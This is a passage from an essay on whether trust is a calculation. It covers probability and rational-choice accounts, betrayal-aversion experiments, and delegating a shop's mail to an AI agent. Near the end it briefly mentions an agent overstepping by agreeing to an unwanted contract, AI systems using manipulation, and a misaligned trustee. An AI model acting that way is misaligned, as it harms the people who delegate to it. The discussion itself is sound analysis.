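The probability account has more trouble with the test. Faulkner borrows Hardin's example of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that his neighbours could rely on him as they would on a clock. If he had slept late one morning, he would have upset their plans but wronged nobody, since he did not take the walk for their sake.

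The neighbours seem to meet Gambetta's definition, since they thought Kant's walk very probable, could not watch him all the time, and planned around the walk. Gambetta might exclude them because they were not considering any kind of cooperation with Kant. But a second example, which Heim takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter, does involve dealings between the two parties. A sexist employer treats his female employees well only because he fears being sued. One of them might put the chance of fair treatment at 0.99, be right, and still say that she doesn't trust him.

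The philosopher Richard Holton described the attitude that seems to be missing in these cases. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), he argues that to trust someone is to rely on them from a "participant stance", an idea he took from Peter Strawson's work on resentment. A person who relies on someone from this stance is ready to feel betrayed if the other lets them down and grateful if the other comes through.

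Holton also thinks people can trust others without a high estimate of their reliability. In one of his examples, a drama student stands blindfolded in a circle of classmates and lets herself fall, relying on them to catch her. She can decide to do this without first believing that they will. In another, a shopkeeper learns that a new assistant was convicted of petty theft and decides to trust him with the till anyway.

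These examples count against Bauer, who says trust is the estimate itself. They are less of a problem for Coleman, since the student and the shopkeeper both put something at another person's disposal and could end up better or worse off. Coleman would say they are placing trust, and that doing so is worthwhile if the gain is large enough for the odds. Potter's example of the employer is harder for Coleman, since under his rule it could be worthwhile for a woman to accept the job even though she distrusts the man.

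Baier and Holton can both accept that people may weigh the odds first. Peter can lend John the 20 euros because he calculates that John will probably repay them, and still feel betrayed if John keeps them. This supports Cohen against Williamson, because it suggests that a calculation can come before trust without replacing it. It also raises the question of whether Peter should have counted being betrayed as a loss in L.

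Cohen's account also has trouble with cases where nobody has made a commitment. Faulkner argues that the most basic kind of trust is a general attitude towards people. We walk past strangers and take it for granted that they won't attack us. He quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed that someone who says "I promise not to murder you" is unlikely to reassure us. Cohen could say that strangers make an implicit commitment to leave each other alone, but then "commitment" would mean little more than that people ought not to attack each other.

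### Odds that nobody can state

Möllering, who introduced the journal issue containing Cohen's paper, analysed citations in 432 articles as part of a survey of the debate. He concluded that one of the main issues was uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's sense, where people can't measure the odds, as distinct from risk, where they can.

James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, uses this distinction to argue that people can calculate and still be vulnerable to betrayal. James agrees that it isn't trust when safeguards guarantee that the other party has an incentive to perform, because the trustor is no longer vulnerable. But under uncertainty, a person can think as carefully as possible and still be exposed. *Trust under bounded rationality* argues that Williamson would be right to call "trust" just another name for risk if human reason had no limits, but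 that people with limited minds still need the word.

This is a fair objection to Williamson, whose definition of calculativeness requires people to know the probabilities. Gambetta and Coleman can answer it more easily, because they need only a subjective probability, though a very vague one may be of little help in deciding.

Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, takes the opposite view to Williamson's and considers non-calculative trust a contradiction in terms. He argues that people learn to trust for what they can gain by cooperating, and that they have to hide the calculation from each other and from themselves. Such self-deception probably happens, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that it always does. If a woman sincerely says she never calculated whether to trust her sister, Reich-Graefe can reply that she hid the calculation from herself.

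### What to call it when the trustee is an AI system

The shopkeeper who wants an AI system to answer refund requests meets all four parts of Williamson's definition. She knows how often the system goes wrong, reads each draft because the precaution is worth the time it takes, expects a net gain, and would switch to another system if it offered more. Williamson would therefore tell her to talk about risk and drop the word "trust".

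His worry about the innocent applies here too. Suppose the company selling the system advertises it as AI that customers can trust, and the shopkeeper stops reading the drafts because of this. She would then be making a losing bet. An advertisement that gave the error rate would have been more useful to her.

Mark Ryan reached a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He argues that AI systems satisfy the rational-choice account of trust, but that this account describes only reliance. Other accounts require a trustee that has feelings or that people can hold responsible, and he thinks AI systems meet neither requirement. He also warns that calling a system trustworthy may distract people from the responsibility of those who make and use it. Williamson excluded the shopkeeper's case from trust because she calculates, but Ryan would exclude it even if she did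 not.

For Cohen, the question is whether an AI system can make a commitment. A system can produce the sentence "I will ask you before I refund more than 50 euros", and the shopkeeper could test whether this makes any difference to what it does. Suppose the system breaks the limit in 10 trials out of 100 when it has not produced the sentence, and in 3 out of 100 when it has. The sentence is then good evidence, and she would be right to raise her estimate that the system will keep to the limit from 0.90 to 0.97. But she would also treat a warning light as evidence in this way, and Cohen's definition requires an obligation as well.

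It is hard to see how the system could have an obligation. We normally expect someone who breaks an obligation to answer for it, for example by apologising or paying for the damage. The shopkeeper can replace the system, but she can't get compensation from it.

Someone who thinks AI systems can make commitments could point out that firms have no feelings either, yet Cohen allows that firms can make commitments and trust one another. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks commitment requires feelings. But a firm has people who can decide to keep its promises, and money to pay for its failures. Until something similar is true of an AI system, it seems better to treat its promises as evidence about what it will do, or as commitments by a company that has chosen to stand behind them.

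In that case the shopkeeper can rely on the system and trust the company. If the company has promised not to keep her customers' letters and she takes its word for it, she trusts it in Cohen's sense, and the company betrays her if it keeps the letters. If she relies on a contract with penalties instead, Cohen would say that she doesn't trust the company on that point. Her customers rely on her shop's implicit commitment to deal honestly with them. If the system promises a customer money and the shop refuses to pay, the customer has a grievance against the shop, even though the system wrote the reply.

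Some philosophers would say that she can trust the system itself. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that one way to trust something is to rely on it and stop questioning whether it is reliable, as a climber does with a rope. He thinks people can trust search engines and online calendars in this way, and can even feel betrayed by them, because these tools have become part of how people think and act.

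Marsh made a similar point about parents who stop considering the odds once they have left for the cinema. By this standard, the shopkeeper doesn't trust the system while she reads every draft, and may come to trust it when she stops wondering whether she should. Nguyen's account describes well what it is like to depend on a familiar tool. It also shows why people should be careful about coming to trust one, since a system can become less reliable after its user stops asking whether it is reliable.

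The choice of word also affects what the shopkeeper should do when something goes wrong. If she was only betting on the system, a bad reply is a loss and evidence that she may need to lower p. If she was also relying on the company's word that the system would never send such a reply, the company owes her an explanation and perhaps compensation, no matter how many good replies the system has written.

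## Whether the loss term captures vulnerability

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable, and said that Gambetta's definition left vulnerability out. Many researchers have since included it in their own definitions. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, cites a popular definition from 1998, in which a trustor intends to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another person.

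Rational-choice theorists reply that a person is vulnerable when he has something to lose, and Coleman's rule already counts that as L. This reply works for Coleman, who said that a trustor must end up worse off if the trustee proves untrustworthy. It works less well for Gambetta, because Peter's estimate of the chance that John will repay is the same for a loan of 20 euros as for one of 2,000, although the larger loan would make Peter far more vulnerable.

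Being vulnerable to a person may also involve more than standing to lose money. Suppose a trustor hands over his 10 dollars in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, and the trustee chooses to keep 22 dollars and leave him with 8. A lottery could produce the same payoffs, with 22 dollars going to a stranger whenever he lost, but his loss would then be due to chance and not to the choice of someone he relied on. If L covers vulnerability, being let down has to be a cost that a trustor can add to the 2 dollars he lost.

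Economists and psychologists have tested this by comparing how people treat a stranger with how they treat a lottery that has the same payoffs.

### Naming the odds in advance

In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, each trustor had to name the lowest probability of a good result at which they would give up a guaranteed 10 dollars. The trustees said whether they would share if they had the chance. If the proportion of trustees willing to share was at least as high as a trustor's figure, the money went to that trustor's partner, whose answer decided the result. Otherwise, the trustor kept the 10 dollars.

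The trustors' answers could not change the odds, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Someone who would accept 0.4 but asked for 0.6 would only miss some bets he wanted to take. The break-even probability to compare their answers with is 2/7, or about 0.29.

Two other groups answered the same question about a draw of marbles from an urn. For one group, the draw affected only their own earnings. For the other, it also determined whether a second, passive player received 15 dollars or 22, the same amounts as the trustee did in the trust game.

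| What decides the result | Who else it affects | Number deciding | Average probability demanded | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles | Nobody | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Marbles | A passive player | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The trustee | The trustee | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The passive player's earnings made no significant difference, so the trustors were probably not put off by a stranger ending up with more money. They were put off by having a person decide the outcome. The gap between 0.32 and 0.54 is too large to be chance, even with groups this small, but all the participants were students.

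Bohnet and colleagues explain the gap by "betrayal aversion" and give a formula for it. In Coleman's terms, if B is what being betrayed costs a trustor on top of the money, the threshold becomes

(L + B)/(L + B + G)

With L at 2 dollars and G at 5, we would expect a demand of 0.32 from someone who felt the possible loss as 2.35 dollars, perhaps out of ordinary caution, and a demand of 0.54 from someone who felt it as 5.87 dollars. Going by these averages, B is about 3.50 dollars, more than the 2 dollars a trustor stood to lose.

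Bohnet and colleagues repeated the experiment with 688 more students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, scaling the payoffs to the hourly wage of a student research assistant in each country. In the table below, the second column is for the lottery with a passive player, and the last column gives the proportion of trustees who said they would share.

| Country | Demanded of marbles | Demanded of a person | Difference | Trustees who would share |
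|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| China | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Oman | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Switzerland | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Turkey | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| All six | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | |

People demanded more of a person in every country. The difference was statistically significant overall and in four of the six countries, but not in Brazil or China. Each country's figure comes from 21 to 49 people, so the experiment can't show that Brazilians and Chinese don't mind betrayal.

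This reluctance can lower a trustor's expected earnings. Among the Turkish trustees, 46% would have shared, so handing over the money was worth 0.46 × 15 + 0.54 × 8 = 11.22 points on average, compared with a certain 10. A trustor who required at least a 0.49 chance of sharing, the average requirement among Turkish trustors, turned this down.

These figures are thresholds, so they do not depend on how trustworthy people think strangers are. Surveys regularly find that Brazilians trust each other less than people in almost any other country do, yet the Brazilian students did not ask for especially good odds. Bohnet and colleagues point out that people may answer surveys that way because they expect others to behave badly. In Gambetta's terms, their p would be low, but their threshold is much like other people's.

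### Betrayal or loss of control

Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider several concerns other than betrayal that the trustors may have had. A trustor might dislike handing control to another person, find it a burden to judge a stranger's character, want to avoid putting the stranger in an awkward position, or dislike profiting from someone's kindness.

Giving up control affects the formula differently from betrayal, because the trustor gives it up even if everything goes well. If this costs him K, the threshold changes as it did for the man who enjoyed writing to his sister, and becomes

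(L + K)/(L + G)

A K of about 1.80 dollars raises the threshold from 2/7 to 0.54, whereas B would have to be about 3.90 dollars to do the same. The two costs also lead to different behaviour when the trustor is certain of the trustee. If he minds only betrayal, he will trust however large B is, but if his K is larger than G, he will not.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that their data can't separate these explanations, since a person's threshold doesn't reveal which result he dislikes. They favour betrayal as the explanation because of other experiments, in which employers could offer workers a high wage in the hope that they would work hard. Employers were willing to pay for the chance to punish workers who took the money and shirked, which would be odd for someone who only disliked losing control. But this is evidence about how people feel after a betrayal, and the trustors named their odds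 before they knew whether they would be betrayed.

Other work that Bohnet and colleagues cite has the same gap. In a survey on crime and unsafe products, respondents felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidents with the same consequences, and chose heavier hypothetical punishments for the betrayals. In an experiment with the hormone oxytocin, people who had taken it were more willing to trust a partner with money but no more willing to take a risk on a lottery. This suggests that people treat risks from other people as a separate category, though it doesn't show whether they are worried about betrayal or control.

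### A price for being wronged

Assuming the trustors minded betrayal, their answers imply that they could weigh it against money. The average American trustor would accept a 46% chance of betrayal for a 54% chance of 5 extra dollars. Someone who thought no gain could make up for being betrayed would have asked for certainty. So when a person is deciding whether to trust, L can include being wronged along with the other losses.

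Being wronged isn't necessarily just a larger loss. Suppose the organisers promise to top up a trustor's earnings to 10 dollars whenever the trustee takes the larger part. The trustor can no longer lose money, so L is zero. If the trustee takes the larger part, the trustor can still complain that the trustee treated him badly, and he might reasonably want an apology.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser observe that the law also treats deliberate wrongs differently, letting the parties to a contract exclude liability for accidental harm but not for intentional harm. If a deliberate wrong were only an accident that caused a larger loss, it is hard to see why two willing parties couldn't agree on a price for it in advance. Their economic explanation is that people will not deal with each other unless the law deters betrayal. This may explain why the rule is useful, but the rule still depends on distinguishing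 a wrong from a loss.

B also makes it harder to define trust by the formula. An urn can't betray anyone, so for a lottery B is zero. It is above zero only if the trustor already thinks of the trustee as someone who ought not to let him down. Adding B to the formula helps predict when people will hand over money, but it assumes the attitude that Baier and Holton said the probability account leaves out. In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, Bohnet herself says that trust is also "about the willingness to be betrayed". This is close to what Mayer and his colleagues meant, and it goes beyond a willingness to lose 2 dollars.

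### People who trust against the odds

Other experimenters have found that people will take a risk on a stranger that they would refuse to take on a lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, used a game in which the trustor could keep 5 dollars or hand them to a trustee, who then had 20 dollars and could return 10 or keep everything. G and L are both 5 dollars, so the threshold is 0.5.

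They first asked 77 students at Cornell what they would do as trustees and sorted the answers into groups. This let them truthfully tell 40 trustors that they had an 80% chance of getting money back, and another 35 that they had a 46% chance. Each trustor also decided whether to bet $5 on a lottery with the same odds, without knowing which of the two decisions would count.

| Chance of getting 10 dollars | Bet on the lottery | Handed money to the trustee |
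|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| 46% | 28.6% | 54.3% |

With a 46% chance of success, taking the risk was worth 4.60 dollars on average, less than the 5 dollars people could keep. Most people rightly refused the lottery, but over half trusted a stranger on the same terms.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning report that the odds had no significant influence on trust. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the proportion who trusted rose from 54% to 70%, and with only 75 people a real effect of that size can easily fail to reach significance. Their claim that the odds mattered more to the lottery than to the trust game is better supported, because they tested it directly.

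Dunning and colleagues summarise their earlier experiments, which used the trustors' own estimates. In the first, trustors put the chance of getting money back at 45% on average but wanted a 62% chance before they would bet the same amount on a lottery. In the second, the figures were 59% and 75%. Only about 30% of participants expected odds as good as they would have wanted from a lottery, yet 64% trusted in the first experiment and 56% in the second. Participants also underestimated the trustees, 79% of whom chose to give money back in the first experiment and 90% in the second.

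These results seem to contradict Bohnet and Zeckhauser's, and later experimenters have found differences in both directions. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think much of the disagreement comes from how trustors were asked. Bohnet and Zeckhauser had them state in advance the terms on which they would deal with strangers in general, while Fetchenhauer and Dunning had them say yes or no to a particular partner.

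Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the organisers told trustors they already had a partner, over 60% handed over the money. When the organisers said they would assign a partner only if the trustor decided to hand over the money, about 35% did.

A second difference between the games is that Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trustees got nothing unless someone trusted them, so the trustors might have felt selfish about keeping the money. This difference seems to matter less. The economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels offered people a choice between a sure sum and a gamble that also affected someone else. About 46% gambled when the sure sum left the other person with nothing, and 48% gambled when it left both people with the same amount.

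People demand better odds from other people than from chance when they name their terms beforehand, but this extra demand can disappear or reverse when they face a particular person. Without a betrayal term, Coleman's formula would predict too much trust in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game and too little in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's, where adding the term would make the prediction worse.

### Trust as a felt obligation

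Dunning and colleagues explain this excess of trust by a social norm. People feel they ought to trust a stranger, because refusing would imply that the stranger is dishonest. To test this, they sometimes made the partner flip a coin to decide whether to return the money. This gave the trustor slightly better odds and put nobody's honesty in question, but the proportion who handed over the money fell from 67% to 44%. Participants also said keeping their 5 dollars was less rude when a coin would decide.

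The partner's freedom therefore made people more willing to take the risk in this game, but less willing in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's.

Dunning and colleagues also asked participants how they would feel about each choice. Those who expected to feel tense or guilty if they kept the money were the most likely to hand it over. Across several studies, this feeling of obligation accounted for 13% of the variation in people's decisions, compared with 9% for their estimate of the chance of repayment and 0.3% for their attitude to risk. Participants also said they would feel betrayed if the partner kept everything, but how strongly they expected to feel this did not predict whether they handed over the money.

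Other motives seem less likely. Making the decision completely private did not reduce trust, so trustors were probably not trying to impress anyone. They also did not seem to be making a gift to the partner, since people were no more willing to bet on a coin flip when it would also pay a second person than when they played alone.

Dunning and colleagues found that students were much more likely to take a risk in a trust game than in a game that had the same payoffs but looked more like a contest, in which both players chose at once. In two studies, with 121 and 97 students, 63% and 56% took the risk in the trust game, compared with 31% and 36% in the other. Students had somewhat higher expectations of their partner in the trust game, but this explained only part of the gap. When the researchers told participants afterwards that the two games were essentially the same, many looked puzzled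 and went back through their questionnaires.

A rational-choice theorist can make room for this obligation too. If refusing to trust costs D in guilt or embarrassment, the outside option is worth less by that amount, and the threshold falls to

(L − D)/(L + G)

In the game with odds of 46%, any D above 40 cents makes trusting worthwhile. D has to be larger in the first of the earlier experiments. Someone who wants a 62% chance of winning before betting 5 dollars to win 10 feels the loss as about 8.20 dollars, so D would have to be over 2 dollars to lower his threshold to 45%.

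A theorist who can set B and D after seeing the results can explain any level of trust, so the rule predicts nothing unless the two terms are measured some other way. People's reports of how tense they would feel are a start on measuring D. The evidence for B is weaker, since the strength of the betrayal that people expected to feel did not predict their choices when they had a partner in front of them. Both costs may also matter less as the stakes rise. If betrayal would have felt to the Hambros manager like losing another £500, on a loan with a gain of £20,000, his threshold would have risen only from 0.9091 to 0.9093. A game for 5 dollars therefore does not show that people feel obliged to lend £200,000.

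The people who handed over money probably did not all trust their partners, either. In one set of studies, 41% of those who handed it over said they did not want to or were unsure whether they wanted to, while only 18% said they should not or were unsure whether they should. Someone who expects to lose his money but hands it over to avoid seeming rude is being polite, and Gambetta would say that his trust is low. Dunning and colleagues say that people in these games are distrustful in their beliefs but trusting in their actions.

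### Whether people weigh the odds

Evidence that people do not calculate is different from evidence that trust is not a calculation. Whether people calculate is a question about how they make decisions, and experimenters can test it by changing the odds and seeing whether people respond.

Evans and Krueger (2017) found that people use the chance of repayment more when it is brought to their attention. In their online experiment, 244 Americans played 24 rounds of a trust game with varying payoffs. One group estimated the chance of repayment only after making all their decisions, a second estimated it just before each decision, and a third read what proportion of trustees would share. For each 0.01 rise in the probability, the odds that a participant would trust rose by under 1% in the first group, about 6% in the second and over 13% in the third. About 55% of decisions in each group were to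 trust, so having the probability in mind made people more selective about when to trust, but not more trusting overall.

Their second study, with 200 people, compared trusting a partner with taking a gamble that had the same payoffs and stated probabilities. People trusted in 52% of cases and gambled in 44%, which fits with Fetchenhauer and Dunning's finding that people take more risks on a partner than on a gamble. But a rise of 0.01 in the stated probability increased the odds of trusting by about 8% and the odds of gambling by about 4%, whereas Fetchenhauer and Dunning had found that the probability mattered more to the gamble.

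Evans and Krueger suggest that earlier researchers had compared vague guesses about people with exact odds for lotteries. That may be true of some studies, but it can't explain Fetchenhauer and Dunning's results, because their participants had exact odds for both. Another possibility is that people who play 24 rounds with changing numbers start to pay attention to the numbers, while someone making a single decision about one stranger pays more attention to the stranger.

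Evans and Krueger had found earlier that people respond more to a change in the payoffs than to a change in the probability, even when both alter the expected value of trusting by the same amount. They think this is because trustors can read the payoffs directly but have to work out the probability by asking what the trustee would gain from cheating. Many trustors never look at the trustee's payoffs, so their calculation is rough and uses whatever is easy to see.

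Bohnet and Zeckhauser's results are compatible with trust as calculation, because their trustors compared a sure sum with a risky one and named a threshold, as Coleman's rule requires. The results are evidence that money does not measure everything in L. The coin-flip experiment is better evidence that people decide on grounds other than expected gain, although a theorist who accepts D can still describe them as weighing one disadvantage against another.

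In the experiments, people behaved differently when a person rather than chance would decide the result, either asking for better odds or accepting worse ones, even though the payoffs to the trustor were the same. An account that mentions only payoffs and odds therefore leaves out a difference that affects how trustors behave. This doesn't settle whether trust is a calculation, because that is a question about what trust is.

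### When the trustee is a computer

According to Fetchenhauer and Dunning, Daniel Houser and colleagues (2006) had some people play a version of the trust game with a computer, which decided arbitrarily how much money to send back. Willingness to take risks, measured separately, predicted how people behaved with the computer but not how others behaved with a human trustee. This suggests that people treated the computer as a lottery. A system that answers politely and appears to make choices might affect people differently.

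If people treat AI systems in this way, Coleman's original rule should fit the shopkeeper better than it fits the players it has mostly been tested on. She has no reason to feel that not using a program insults it, so D is zero, and on most accounts the program can't wrong her, so B is zero too. She may still dislike giving up control over what her customers read, in which case K would raise her threshold no matter how reliable the system became.

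She could still feel betrayed by the company that sells the system. Suppose she trusted its claim to have tested the system's answers, and each wrong answer would make her feel cheated, which she counts as losing another 5 euros. For refund requests, where L is 200 and G is 10, this raises the threshold only from 0.952 to 0.953. For questions about opening hours, where L is 5 and G is 10, it raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.50. She can safely ignore that feeling when she decides about refunds, but if she thought the company had lied to her, she might reasonably refuse to let the system answer the easy questions.

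## Whether a probability can cover open-ended discretion

Coleman's rule suits refund replies because the shopkeeper can name the action she wants and sort the results into good and bad. Much trust is more open-ended. If she asks a friend to look after the shop while she is away for a fortnight, the friend has to work out what that requires. She might say she is 95% sure of the friend. The dispute is about whether that 95% is the probability of any definite event, and whether she could say what she stands to gain or lose.

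### Leaving something in another person's care

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), starts from the things people care about but can't always guard themselves. She can't always watch her stamp collection or take her rubber tree with her when she travels, so she has to leave them with other people, presumably people she trusts. In her Tanner Lectures on trust, she says believing in other people's goodwill and competence makes us willing to give them "discretionary powers in matters of concern to us".

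Suppose a collector leaves his albums in a neighbour's care for a month, and a pipe bursts above the shelf. She has to decide whether to move the albums, whether to separate the wet pages or leave them for an expert, how much of his money to spend on the expert, and whether to wake him in another time zone. He never mentioned pipes, but he trusted her to notice what the albums needed and do something sensible about it.

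She could also do too much. If a dealer offers a good price for some duplicates and she sells them, she has gone beyond what the owner left to her, even if he would have made the same sale. Baier recognised that a trustor also relies on the trustee to see where her discretion ends, and that this becomes harder as her discretion grows.

According to *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on Baier's moral philosophy, she assumes that people begin by trusting each other without choosing to, so she doesn't think of trust as a bet that someone decides to make. She thinks we need to explain why people stop trusting, or begin to trust someone else, more than why they trust at all. This describes trust in a neighbour of twenty years better than trust in new software, which people usually choose to use.

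Now suppose the shopkeeper gives an AI agent access to the shop's mailbox and tells it to deal with the mail while she is on holiday. A supplier writes that its prices will go up unless she objects by Friday. A customer threatens to sue. The landlord offers a new lease, and someone sends a convincing invoice for goods she never ordered. Her instruction leaves the agent to decide whether to answer, wait, pay, refuse or forward in each case, and several of the choices would be defensible.

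### Results that nobody has listed

A defender of the probability account can define the action more broadly. The shopkeeper could let X be "handles the mail in a way I'd be content with" and put p at 0.9. Gambetta's definition allows this, since it doesn't limit how general an action can be. Setting G and L is harder, because the outcomes the shopkeeper would be unhappy with range from a clumsy apology to a ten-year lease on the wrong terms.

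She can drop Coleman's two results and use a longer list, with a last line for whatever she hasn't thought of.

| Result | Probability | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles the mail well | 0.90 | 300 euros |
| It makes a mess that she can sort out | 0.08 | −200 euros |
| Something she hasn't thought of | 0.02 | ? |

The first two lines contribute 270 − 16 = 254 euros. She should therefore go ahead unless she expects the last line to cost more than 254/0.02 = 12,700 euros on average. If the last line's probability is 0.04 and the agent handles the mail well with probability 0.88, the limit falls to 6,200 euros. Her decision depends mostly on the last line, but she has no records from which to judge whether 0.02 or 0.04 is right, and she can't estimate the average cost of events she can't describe.

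Critics conclude that trust isn't a calculation when discretion is open-ended. Furlong describes two ways of understanding the limits of human reason. Economists such as Williamson emphasise that gathering information takes resources, so people use rules of thumb to get by with less of it. Other social scientists think that some calculations are too hard even for someone who has all the information. Drivers approaching a crossroads, for example, can't work out who will go first, because each driver's choice depends on what the others expect. A shared rule, such as giving way to traffic from the right, solves the problem. Furlong suggests that trust can be a shared norm of this kind, which makes a complicated situation manageable. He calls it "non-Bayesian" because nobody can reduce it to a probability.

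This describes the collector quite well. People who agree to mind something generally take care of it, and he relies on that without calculating anything. But neighbours have had a long time to learn that norm. People have hardly begun to settle what an AI agent should do with someone else's mail, so the shopkeeper has little to rely on when she can't calculate.

Karpik makes a related criticism, that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement. In his view, Williamson's argument requires the two parties to share a space for calculation and observe the same world. The collector and his neighbour may do neither. He may think a torn corner ruins a stamp while she thinks it hardly matters, and neither has ever had to say so. Before he could calculate, he would have to judge what counts as damage, and she would have to do the same when the pipe burst.

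The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's best-known idea about trust is that it helps people cope with complexity. More things could happen than anyone can think through, and a person who trusts acts as if some of them won't. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000), his chapter in Gambetta's volume, distinguishes trust from confidence. People who leave home every morning without a weapon are confident, because they don't consider the alternative. Parents who hire a babysitter are trusting, because they could have stayed at home and will blame themselves if the evening goes badly.

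Luhmann adds that trust is possible only where the damage might be greater than the advantage. Otherwise, he says, the choice is just rational calculation. In Coleman's terms, the possible loss L has to be larger than the possible gain G, so the threshold probability is above 0.5. By this test, handing over money in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game isn't trust, because G is 5 dollars and L is 2. But a large L doesn't prevent anyone from calculating. The shopkeeper's calculation is hard because she doesn't know how much she could lose, whereas the Hambros manager knew, and could calculate easily even though he could lose far more than he could gain.

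Luhmann is more persuasive about what people lose by refusing to trust. He says that people who lack trust see a doctor too late and don't invest when the future is uncertain. His example is wealthy Brazilians who put their money into superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of into industry. Similarly, a shopkeeper who delegated only the tasks she could list would spend her holiday reading mail.

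A probability theorist can reply that the collector handed over his albums, so he must have thought the risk worth taking. If he would have paid 50 euros to keep them in a bank vault, but not 500, we can roughly estimate the loss he feared. This is true, but it describes a decision he has already made, so it doesn't help the shopkeeper, who is still deciding.

### Giving a value to someone else's choices

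*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) has a better reply, because it doesn't require the trustor to predict what the trustee will do. In its model, a decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff in every possible state of the world. The trustor has a probability for each state, and each state includes what the trustee believes. She can therefore work out which option the trustee would choose in each state and average the payoffs, weighted by the states' probabilities. That average is the value to her of letting the trustee decide.

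Their simplest example has a trustor, Alice, a trustee, Bob, and two states that Alice thinks equally likely. Bob gives the first state a probability of 0.8 if it is true, and the second 0.9 if it is true. One option gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, while the other does the reverse. Alice expects 0 from either option. Bob would choose the right one in both states, so letting him decide is worth 1 to her, although she can't say which option he will take.

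Herrmann and colleagues use this model to ask when Alice should let Bob make any decision for her, which they call universal delegation. She should do this only if, in every possible decision problem, she expects at least as much from Bob's choice as from any option she could take herself.

If Alice and Bob want the same things, this comes down to a condition called total trust. Let X be any quantity that depends on the state of the world, and t any number. Write E_A for what Alice expects and E_B for what Bob expects. Alice totally trusts Bob if

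E_A[X, given that E_B(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t

Alice totally trusts Bob if, for any quantity X and any threshold t, she would expect X to be at least t if she learned that Bob does. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that Alice should delegate every decision to Bob if and only if she totally trusts him.

Alice needs total trust in Bob to delegate every decision to him. Suppose that when Bob expects a deal to be worth at least 1,000 euros, Alice expects it to be worth only 800. Given a choice between the deal and a certain 1,000 euros, Bob will take the deal whenever he expects at least that much from it, and on those occasions Alice expects to be 200 euros worse off than with the certain sum. She should therefore make that choice herself. One such quantity is enough to rule out universal delegation, however good Bob is at everything else.

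Herrmann and colleagues then let Bob's values differ from Alice's, which makes the condition even more demanding. For every pair of acts, if Alice would prefer one to the other after learning exactly what Bob believes and wants, Bob must prefer it too. Suppose Bob differs from Alice only in liking to answer letters quickly. For some letter, he will consider a quick reply slightly better and she will consider it slightly worse. If that letter could turn up, Alice would do better to answer it herself. Similarly, the proof takes any disagreement and constructs a decision problem in which nothing else matters. It assumes that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and values, and that the possible acts include all the combinations needed to construct such a problem.

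### Delegating one kind of decision

Alice needs much less from Bob if she delegates only one kind of decision. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. Bob will put it at either 0.6 or 0.4, and Alice is sure it will rain if he says 0.6 and stay dry if he says 0.4.

If the price is between 40 and 60 cents, Bob will buy the ticket only when it is going to rain. At any other price he will do what Alice would have done, so she can't lose by letting him decide. Yet they disagree about what the ticket is worth. If he says 0.6, Alice would pay 90 cents for it and Bob would refuse.

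Delegating can also be rational when Alice and Bob want different things. In another example, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, each equally likely. The average is −12.50, so Alice would leave it shut. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box. But he values money by its square root, so losing 400 dollars seems to him only four times as bad as losing 25, and he opens the box more often than Alice would like.

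| Who decides | When the box gets opened | Average worth to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Never | 0 |
| Bob, if he shared her values | When he has ruled out −400 | 29.17 dollars |
| Bob, with his own values | When he has ruled out −400 or 25 | 22.92 dollars |

Bob's different values cost Alice 6.25 dollars, but his information is worth more than that to her. Herrmann and colleagues add a fee of 50 dollars and conclude that Alice should still delegate. That is a mistake, because she gains only 22.92 dollars on average before the fee. Their general point still holds for any fee below that amount.

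A trustee may also meet opportunities the trustor would never have had, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In their example, Alice comes across three kinds of box, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last kind shut, so she averages 0.67 per box she comes across. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he also comes across two kinds worth 2.50 and 5, so he averages 1.90. Alice should let him choose, and would still gain if he kept anything less than 1.23 per box.

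Reach can make up for much worse misalignment than this. Even if Bob is trying to harm Alice, she should delegate to him if his worst option is better for her than her own best one. But reach can also count against a trustee. The shopkeeper's agent might answer a foreign wholesaler whose letter she couldn't have read, but it might also agree to a contract she would have been too busy to consider. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as an option that AI systems may have and people lack.

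### Whether this is a model of discretion

Unlike Coleman's rule, the model lets Alice value Bob's discretion without listing his actions, and see how much his knowledge, values and opportunities each contribute. The shopkeeper could use the same method for a single class of mail, such as suppliers' letters about prices. She could ask how often the agent would choose differently from her, how often it would be right, and what the differences would cost.

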